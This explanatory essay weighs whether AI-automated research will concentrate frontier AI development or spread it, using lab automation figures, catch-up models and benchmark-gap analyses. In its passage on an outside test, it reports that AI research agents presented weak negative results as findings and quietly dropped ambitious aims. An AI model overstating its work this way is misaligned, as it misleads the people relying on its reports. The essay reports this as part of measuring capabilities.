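# Whether AI-automated research would concentrate frontier AI development or spread it to many actors

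## Two predictions about who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now use their existing AI systems for a growing share of the work of designing, training and testing new ones. This practice, called automated AI research, could change how many developers are able to build frontier AI. Some observers expect the number to shrink, because the developer with the best system also has the best help in building the next one. Others expect it to grow, because knowledge leaks, rivals copy models, and the price of any given level of ability keeps falling.

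The disagreement matters for anyone drafting an international rule on frontier AI, because they have to decide the rule's coverage, meaning the set of developers and host states it must bind to achieve its purpose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, argues that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Any developer that carried on could take the lead. The essay also notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build. A list of developers drawn up today could be badly out of date by the time it takes effect, because most of the named companies might have fallen out of contention or new ones might have appeared in states that never signed.

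### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The model works through an enormous body of text and code, predicts what comes next, and shifts its parameters a little after each error. Developers then train it further on examples of good work and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where it makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. A single training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

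Building frontier AI takes four inputs: computing power, data, methods and researchers. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Developers use it for the main training run, for smaller experiments beforehand, and for running finished models. Data includes human writing, expert demonstrations and, increasingly, material that models generate. Methods are the algorithms and training recipes that researchers find to get more out of the same chips and data. A common way to combine the inputs is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data used with it. On this measure, a developer that doubles its efficiency gains as much as one that doubles its chips.

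Automated research multiplies the number of researchers, who in turn develop more methods. It helps somewhat with data, since AI systems can write practice problems and build training environments. It does little to increase the supply of chips in the short run, because factories and data centres take years to build. The increase in research labour could still be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. However, running these automated researchers would leave fewer chips for their experiments.

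Research also involves several tasks, and AI systems are better at some than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. Most existing benchmarks test coding, and much less is known about how well AI systems choose ideas.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

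The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and are about its own work. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, examined what the eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise, line for line, as the old. In every economic model Kwa tried, a researcher's effective output more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

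Code is only part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader estimate. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that it completed that work with only high-level human supervision. Dunya News reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that AI collaborated on over 90% of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues put the share that Claude led in March at 1%. Even if the August figure is too high, a rise that large in five months is hard to attribute to measurement error.

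Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another trial, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling performance in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

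The models' research judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, then asked its models to propose a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, rated the best April 2026 model's proposal above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

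OpenAI's account is similar. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, a measure of effort rather than results. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI aims to progress from an automated intern to an automated researcher by March 2028.

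AI agents did poorly in the best outside test of open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, and computing credits. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised the work, they added caveats and carried on, and they finished with more than half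 the usage budget unspent. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the two papers, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Newer models have since been released, but the weakness remains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

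The two predictions most need a measure of how much AI-automated research speeds up progress. METR sent a small team to examine Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI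 developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could use its research knowledge.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, because they are one input among several. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Effective compute is a product, so the growth rates of its two factors add. Suppose that chips and efficiency used to contribute one unit of growth each. To double the total from two units to four while chips still contribute one, efficiency has to contribute three, which is three times its old rate. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Better efficiency in turn comes from labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of each:

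rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays fixed, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty, to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. By the same calculation, a developer that multiplies its research labour by ten without adding chips moves about twice as fast, which is a reason not to expect too much from automation alone.

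### Concentration among developers and inside one developer

People who worry that automated research will concentrate power are often thinking of power within a single company rather than how many actors build frontier AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could decide to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities with few checks on them.

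This can happen without anyone planning it. Skilled staff are expensive compared with AI systems that do the same work, and a company that keeps them out of loyalty or caution may fall behind competitors that replace them. As researchers leave, or stay with less to do, the company loses people who understand what it is building and who might have objected in a meeting or gone to a regulator. The remaining executives and senior research directors are easier to threaten, buy off or replace because there are fewer of them. The opposite could also happen for a time. Higher output per worker can make it worth hiring more workers, and a company could assign some of its AI systems to audit its decisions.

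This kind of concentration can occur with any number of developers. Ten companies could share the frontier with five people in charge of each, or one company could be alone at the frontier with thousands of staff and on-site inspectors. The coverage of an international rule depends on how many frontier companies exist and which states host them.

### What each prediction claims

The concentration prediction holds that, as AI systems take over AI research, the developer with the best system will improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs, until only one or two developers remain at the frontier. It rests on five premises:

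1. A better AI system makes its developer's research much faster.
2. The gains compound: each improvement speeds up the next, and neither a shortage of good ideas nor limits on chips and training time end the process early.
3. The leader does its research with systems that its rivals cannot get.
4. What the leader learns stays inside the company for longer than rivals need to catch up.
5. Rivals cannot make up with computing power what they lack in research speed.

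The spread prediction holds that, as AI systems take over AI research, the abilities of leading systems will reach other developers so quickly and cheaply that more of them, in more countries, will be at the frontier. It has four:

1. Followers can acquire much of a leader's ability through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) or by building on open weights, the published parameters of a trained model.
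2. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast enough that newcomers arrive while that level still counts as the frontier.
3. Followers can rent or download capable AI researchers, so that a small staff no longer holds them back.
4. Followers can get enough chips.

The evidence from 2026 supports the first premise of the concentration prediction, though only at one company and mainly for tasks with clear answers. It also supports the prediction that development will spread. If Claude can do a quarter of Anthropic's research work, a customer with access to a similar model can automate some of its own research, and a firm short of experts may have the most to gain. Much then depends on how far a leading company's private systems are ahead of those it sells. A July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that companies often use new models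 for their own research before releasing them.

Both predictions could also turn out wrong. Several leading developers might speed up together, leaving the group at the frontier almost unchanged. Or automation might stall at today's level while existing abilities spread through the economy, a future that Anthropic considers possible but unlikely. The experts at CSET's workshop did not agree on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. New data may not settle their disagreement, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

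## What it means for the frontier to be narrow or wide

Both predictions are about how many developers will be at the frontier, and the number depends on whom one counts. There are at least four possibilities:

- record-setters, the developers that can build a model better than any before it
- the leading pack, which is the leader plus every developer whose lag is below a stated limit, such as six months (lag is the time a follower needs to reach a capability level the leader has already reached)
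- developers past a fixed threshold, a level of ability that stays the same while the frontier moves on
- users, meaning anyone who can run a model of that level, even if they could never have trained it

### Counting the developers

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's table of scores, which runs to the end of August 2026, is enough to count three of the four groups.

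| Developers that had... | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| set a record in the past twelve months | 2 | 3 |
| matched or beaten the record of six months earlier | 5 | 5 |
| scored 150 or more | 1 | 10 |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set every record in the table since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but individual models usually don't hold the record for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year, while the next-longest lead lasted only a little over three months.

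OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, when it was the best model available. A year later, ten developers had reached that score, six American and four Chinese. One of them, Thinking Machines, exceeded it by less than a fifth of a point, well within the margin of error. Over the same year, the leading group stayed at five developers. The Chinese company Moonshot joined it, and xAI dropped out because it fell short of the cutoff by less than a tenth of a point.

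Frontier AI has far more users than developers, although nobody keeps a list of the users. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance becomes available within a year in open models that people can download and run on a single consumer graphics card.

Counts of models by training compute show a similar pattern. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a threshold in the EU's AI Act, up from none at the end of 2022. They came from a dozen developers, including Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from 7 at the end of 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028. In the same forecast, the number of models released each year that use at least a tenth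 of the largest model's training compute stays at 14 to 16.

The forecast is about models, and one developer can release several. It is steady partly because Kumar and Manning assume that the industry will keep dividing its computing power between large and small models as it did from 2017 to 2023. A compounding lead of the kind the concentration prediction describes could break that pattern. Kumar and Manning point out that the size of the largest training run limits how many developers can match it. At most two developers can work at that scale if one run takes half of all the computing power used for training in a year, and at most twenty can if it takes 5%.

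*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient methods that explain why the number of developers past a fixed threshold would grow so much faster than the number at the front. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more out of its existing budget. Suppose the largest investor is the first to reach some ability, which the paper calls Capability X. As efficiency improves, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the largest investor has used the same improvements to move well beyond it.

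The counts can also move in opposite directions. The number of developers past a fixed threshold rarely falls, because a developer that passes it stays past it unless it closes or loses its models. The number of record-setters can fall whenever one company takes a lasting lead. If Anthropic set every record from now on, it would be the only record-setter, but at least ten developers would still be above 150.

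The two predictions can therefore both be true if the concentration prediction is about developers who set records and the spread prediction is about developers who pass a fixed threshold. They contradict each other if they are about the same group. They conflict most clearly over the leading pack, because the spread prediction is that newcomers will reach a level that still counts as the frontier when they get there. The pack has neither grown nor shrunk so far, so its size favours neither prediction.

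### Lag and capability gap

Whether a developer belongs to the leading pack depends on its lag, or how far behind the leader it is in time. Lag is easy to confuse with the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment, on a stated measure. A given lag corresponds to a fixed capability gap only while the frontier moves at a steady speed.

Suppose a follower is 93 days behind the leader, and automated research then makes the frontier move ten times faster. If the lag stays at 93 days, the follower will be behind by as much progress as would have taken 930 days, or about two and a half years, at the old pace. Somebody who tracked only the lag would see no change. To keep the capability gap the same, the follower would have to cut its lag to about nine days.

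Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, and 8 points behind on the index. If open and closed models both began to improve twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to about 16 points.

Treaty drafters need a further quantity, which is how long a follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this catch-up time and shows that it can differ a great deal from lag. In Gan's model a follower advances through its own research and through spillover, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader:

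monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining capability gap

A follower that starts six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from spillover. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so it relies increasingly on its own slower research. Catching up therefore takes twelve months, even though the follower started six months behind.

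Catch-up time can also change while the gap stays the same. If both sides pause, neither improves its models, but both keep installing chips. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 if it waited two. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from another group's scenario, so the results illustrate how catch-up time can change independently of the gap, but they are a poor guide to how long a real pause would last.

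### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the capability gap may close even for a follower that never raises its spending. They compare a leader whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model it trains. They assume that each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods multiply the value of that computation by another 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, while the leader's grows fourteenfold.

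Their measure of ability is loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It falls as effective compute, C, rises:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The leader approaches this floor first and then has little room left to improve, while the meek developer keeps coming. The gap starts at zero, grows to a peak and then shrinks. It peaks after this many years:

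ln( ln(leader's yearly growth) / ln(follower's yearly growth) ) ÷ ( 0.155 × ln(leader's growth / follower's growth) )

With these figures, the peak comes about 3.3 years after $1,000 was enough for a leading model. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, moves the peak to about ten years. Faster progress in methods brings it forward. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, and using 6 instead of 2.8 gives a peak after about 2.4 years.

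Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run a model to catch up sooner, since a fixed price buys the use of a model roughly nine times larger each year. This fits their data from a leaderboard of commercial models, where the best of those costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words) had moved close to the best overall. They call their data on training inconclusive. When they used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen.

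The years around the peak have been called a "governance window" because a few large developers are then far ahead of everyone else and regulators can concentrate on them. Those developers can also build up power during those years. But loss is an odd basis for either conclusion. It measures how poorly a model predicts text, which few people care about for its own sake, and a small difference in loss could mean a large difference in what two models can do.

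### Measures on which gaps close

In July 2026 a group that includes all three researchers asked how much of the argument survives on other measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure of performance, P, that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Two developers start with the same effective compute, C₀. The leader's grows by a factor of b every year, and the follower's by a smaller factor, a, which is still greater than 1. They call the measure meek if the gap between the developers eventually vanishes, whatever the starting point and the two growth rates:

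P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as the number of years, t, grows

A measure is called mighty if the gap does not always vanish. On such a measure, the gap may keep growing or settle at a constant size.

Their first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. A bounded measure is a score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of tasks solved. Each developer's score can only rise and can't pass the ceiling, so it must approach some highest value. The leader approaches that value sooner, but it is the same for both developers because each will eventually have any given amount of compute.

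An unbounded measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, has no ceiling. Whether the gap closes then depends on how quickly the measure grows with compute, and the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Take a leader whose effective compute grows tenfold a year and a follower whose compute grows fourfold. After t years the logarithms of their growth are 2.30t and 1.39t. Both keep rising, but the first is always 1.66 times the second. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, ln 1.66, or about 0.51. A measure that grew exactly in line with log log C would thus leave the leader about 0.51 ahead for ever. If the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the gap closes, and if it grows as fast or faster, the gap persists. (The theorem also requires the measure to grow in a regular way once compute is large.)

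The function log log C grows very slowly. Increasing C from 10^25 to 10^50 operations adds only 0.69 to it. Most of the unbounded measures that Fogelson and colleagues survey grow much faster, so they are mighty. For instance, a general capability index based on many benchmarks rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. If a leader's compute keeps growing faster than a follower's, its lead on such an index widens every year.

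The same ability can be measured with or without a ceiling. A chess program on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so win rates against people don't distinguish it from a program on a supercomputer. But if the two programs are rated by how well they play each other, the supercomputer's rating may keep rising. Similarly, a programmer who gives an AI system an hour's work at a time and checks the result cares about its success rate, which can't exceed 100%. Once a cheap model is nearly always right, an expensive one is hardly worth the money. But the expensive model will still be better for a programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible project.

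### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a follower start with models that fail at 20% of the steps in a piece of work. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, which corresponds to this rule:

error = 20% × (growth in effective compute)^(−0.154)

The follower spends the same amount every year, but cheaper chips and shared methods multiply its effective compute by 4 each year. The leader gets the same gain and also multiplies its spending by 2.5 each year, so its effective compute grows tenfold a year. The 2.5-fold spending growth is a cautious assumption, since Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

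A model's success rate on a single step can't exceed 100%, but the length of task it can finish has no upper limit and can be calculated from that rate. If a task has n steps and every one must succeed, the chance of finishing is (1 − error)ⁿ, where error is the chance of failing a single step. The longest task that a model has an even chance of finishing is then about 0.69 ÷ error steps long, so halving the error roughly doubles the task length.

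| Year | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Gap (points) | Leader's task length (steps) | Follower's task length (steps) | Ratio of task lengths | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.6 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 3.7 | 12 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 1.8 | 120 | 29 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 99.98% | 99.72% | 0.3 | 4,200 | 250 | 17 | 8.0 |

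The gap between the leader's and the follower's success rates peaks at 3.7 points between the third and fourth years, halves by the tenth, and nearly disappears by the twentieth. Over the same period, the leader goes from finishing tasks as long as the follower's to finishing tasks 17 times as long. An analyst would conclude from the success rates alone that the follower had caught up, but from the task lengths alone that it had fallen far behind.

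The lag grows throughout, even in the years when the gap in success rates is closing, because the follower needs about 1.66 times as long as the leader to reach any given level. After fifteen months, the follower is more than half a year behind and drops out of a leading pack with a six-month limit. But it eventually passes every fixed threshold. For example, the leader first succeeds at 99% of steps in year 8.4, and the follower does so in year 14.

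For some dangerous abilities, the second date matters most. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is about as dangerous even if the leader's model is far better by then. Society can prepare during the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. In the example, this buffer is more than five years. Other dangers don't depend on a model reaching a particular level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of an attack, and a leader could keep its advantage in both.

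If automated research made the leader's effective compute grow faster every year while the follower kept its old pace, the gap in task length would widen much more quickly. But the gap in success rates can never exceed the follower's error rate, so even a perfect model would be only 2.4 percentage points ahead in year ten. In work where only reliability on ordinary tasks matters, the leader would therefore gain little over a follower that kept improving.

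### How much depends on shared progress

The follower in the example improves only because chips and methods get better for everyone. If that shared progress stopped in year five and the leader kept increasing its spending, the follower's error rate would stay at 6.9%. The gap in success rates would be 5.2 points in year ten instead of 1.8, and it would eventually approach 6.9 points instead of zero.

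Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that shared progress could slow down, for instance because leading companies keep their methods secret, but they argue that the gap still closes eventually unless shared progress stops altogether. This is correct, but it can take decades. Suppose that only cheaper chips reach the follower, so that its effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year while the leader's still grows by a factor of 10. The gap now peaks at about 12 points in year 7 and doesn't fall to 1.8 until year 47. Convergence in the 2070s would be too late to help an international rule that has to work in the 2030s.

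The theorems don't limit the size of the peak either. Fogelson and colleagues also apply their framework to METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can finish, extending a trend in which that length doubles every seven months. They assume the leader and the follower start level at GPT-4 in March 2023. The constants in their published code imply that, on tasks that take a person four hours, the gap in success rates reaches about 47 points around the start of 2028 and almost disappears by 2040. They present these results as stylised estimates, not forecasts. Still, for several years in between, success rates on these tasks would look like strong evidence for concentration, even though they are certain to converge.

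The assumption that the leader's compute grows exponentially matters less. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a measure is meek under exponential growth if and only if it is meek when compute grows as a power of time. If revenue stopped paying for larger training runs, the difference in compute between leader and follower might shrink. A more serious doubt is whether models converge when they learn from more than human text. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by the limited number of skills needed to predict that text. They are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated material, since such models can go beyond anything in the text. Leading developers now rely heavily on both methods.

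Contests in which only rank matters fall outside the framework, because the outcome depends on both developers' abilities. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, a margin of 0.3 points has the same effect as one of 30. Chance can reduce this effect, since a slightly weaker model will sometimes win, and a win rate can measure how often. But in adversarial settings, such as one AI system attacking a network that another defends, each side looks for situations that the other handles badly, and a small difference in average ability may decide most encounters.

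Setting a record also depends on rank, so any lead is enough. The leader in the worked example holds the record in every year after the start, including year 20, when its success rate is only a quarter of a point higher. As developers converge on a bounded measure, any number of them can therefore pass a fixed threshold while only one company remains able to advance the frontier.

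## How far apart developers are in late 2026

Most public measurements of the gap between developers compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, whose developer doesn't release the weights. In 2026 the best open models have mostly come from Chinese companies and the best closed ones from American companies, so commentators often treat the result as the gap between the two countries. This comparison leaves out trailing developers that don't release their best models' weights, including some large American companies.

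### Lag in days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to put models from different years on one scale.

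By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Earlier flagship models had lags in the same range: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3.

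By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days and Ergo's to 177, although neither model had changed. A model falls another day behind every day until something better replaces it, so the lag depends on when someone measures it. It also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counted from that day, Moonshot was 52 days behind. The earlier date is better for a rule that covers developers, because a company has an ability as soon as its model works, whether or not it publishes the weights.

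The average lag of four months on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is longer than Kimi's 64 days partly because it includes the weeks just before a new open model arrives, when the lag is longest. Raschka's figures are for release day, when each follower's lag is shortest.

Another estimate of how far open models lag depended heavily on the choice of test. In *Prediction*, a June post on the blog of the company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) used the Intelligence Index, the main ranking of current models from the company Artificial Analysis. The lag on this index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most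 of the other measures it had grown moderately.

The 18 measures overlap because some are composites of others, and several are old tests that leading models had nearly mastered. But Dborin was right to doubt the straight line, since the best open model was still 93 days behind on Raschka's scale on 3 December.

### The same models on a changed test

The gap between developers looks very different on the Intelligence Index than it does when measured as a lag in days. The index is a weighted average of scores on several tests, which Artificial Analysis replaces as models master them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that leading models had saturated and gave more weight to questions it keeps secret to prevent developers from training on them. A larger revision followed in October.

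The table combines scores that Artificial Analysis published in June, July and October with a September ranking from the newsletter The Code and the standings Willison reported just before the October revision. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* confirms the score of 65 in the last row. The score of 47 comes from Qi Ruifeng's (祁瑞峰, 2026) *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") and is one point above Artificial Analysis' October figure.

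| Date in 2026 | Version of the index | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| 23 October | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
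| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| early December | 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Artificial Analysis scores are not comparable across versions. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September and 53 on version 4.3 later that month. The October revision also changed the order of the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 23 October and 11 points behind it four days later.

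Four tests account for almost all of the 12-point gap on the new version, and Artificial Analysis added or revised all four in October. HLE-Diamond contains difficult academic questions, and CritPt contains research-level physics problems. In Terminal-Bench-Science, an AI agent carries out scientific computing tasks, and in FrontierCode it modifies real software projects. A test's contribution to the gap is the difference between the two scores multiplied by its weight. The last column is based on Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which lists the tests the company treats as private.

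| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points | no |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points | no |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 points | yes |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points | yes |

These contributions add up to at least 11 points. The two models score about the same on the other half of the index, and Kimi has the highest score of any model on one of the tests in that half, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

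The two widest differences are on tests that aren't private, so privacy can't fully explain the gap. Moonshot may still have trained its model to do well on public tests, which would help it less on secret questions. Terminal-Bench-Science, however, was new to the index, so developers had had less reason to prepare for it.

Easy questions also narrow the gaps between models' scores, as does the ceiling on any bounded measure. Artificial Analysis shortened CritPt from 70 questions to 40 by removing 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi can also solve all 30, they would score 78% and 69% on the full set, a difference of 9 points. On the remaining 40 questions, the difference is 16 points.

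Strict scoring has a similar effect. An agent passes a Terminal-Bench-Science task only if its work passes every check. If each task had ten independent checks, a model that passed each check 95% of the time would complete about 60% of the tasks, while a model that passed each one 90% of the time would complete about 35%. A 5-point difference on single checks would become a 25-point difference on whole tasks, which is the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi.

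The gap also depends on how much computing power a model is allowed to use on each task. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which costs about ten times as much. That 23-point range is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54 per task, while Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04, so the gap may have widened recently in part because more was spent on each task.

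Estimates of the gaps between models are generally sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimated how quickly AI prices fall after adjusting for model quality. Excluding benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, hardly changed the ranking of models. But it changed the gaps between them enough to shift the estimated price decline by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

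When the leader is improving quickly, another developer can be many points behind but only a short time behind, even when both are measured on a single scale. On the Progress Index, Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The 31-point gap is about as large as Anthropic's gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which took three months at most.

### Who is near the frontier, and where

In early June 2026, two developers had models above 50 on the Intelligence Index. By mid-July six did, all within ten points of the leader. Qi reports that five months later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held essentially all of the top ten places, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth. Some of this apparent narrowing is due to the harder test.

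More developers count as being at the frontier when the gap is measured in time. With a six-month limit on lag, Moonshot was well within the frontier on 3 December and Amazon was barely within it. The lag for Amazon's Ergo is measured from the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, so Amazon would drop out on about 9 December, eight days after joining. A legal definition based on a cutoff like this would need a rule for companies that cross it repeatedly.

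Moonshot was the only Chinese developer close to the frontier on either measure. On the October version of the index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Every other company in these counts is American, so on late-2026 figures a rule binding only the United States and China could cover them all.

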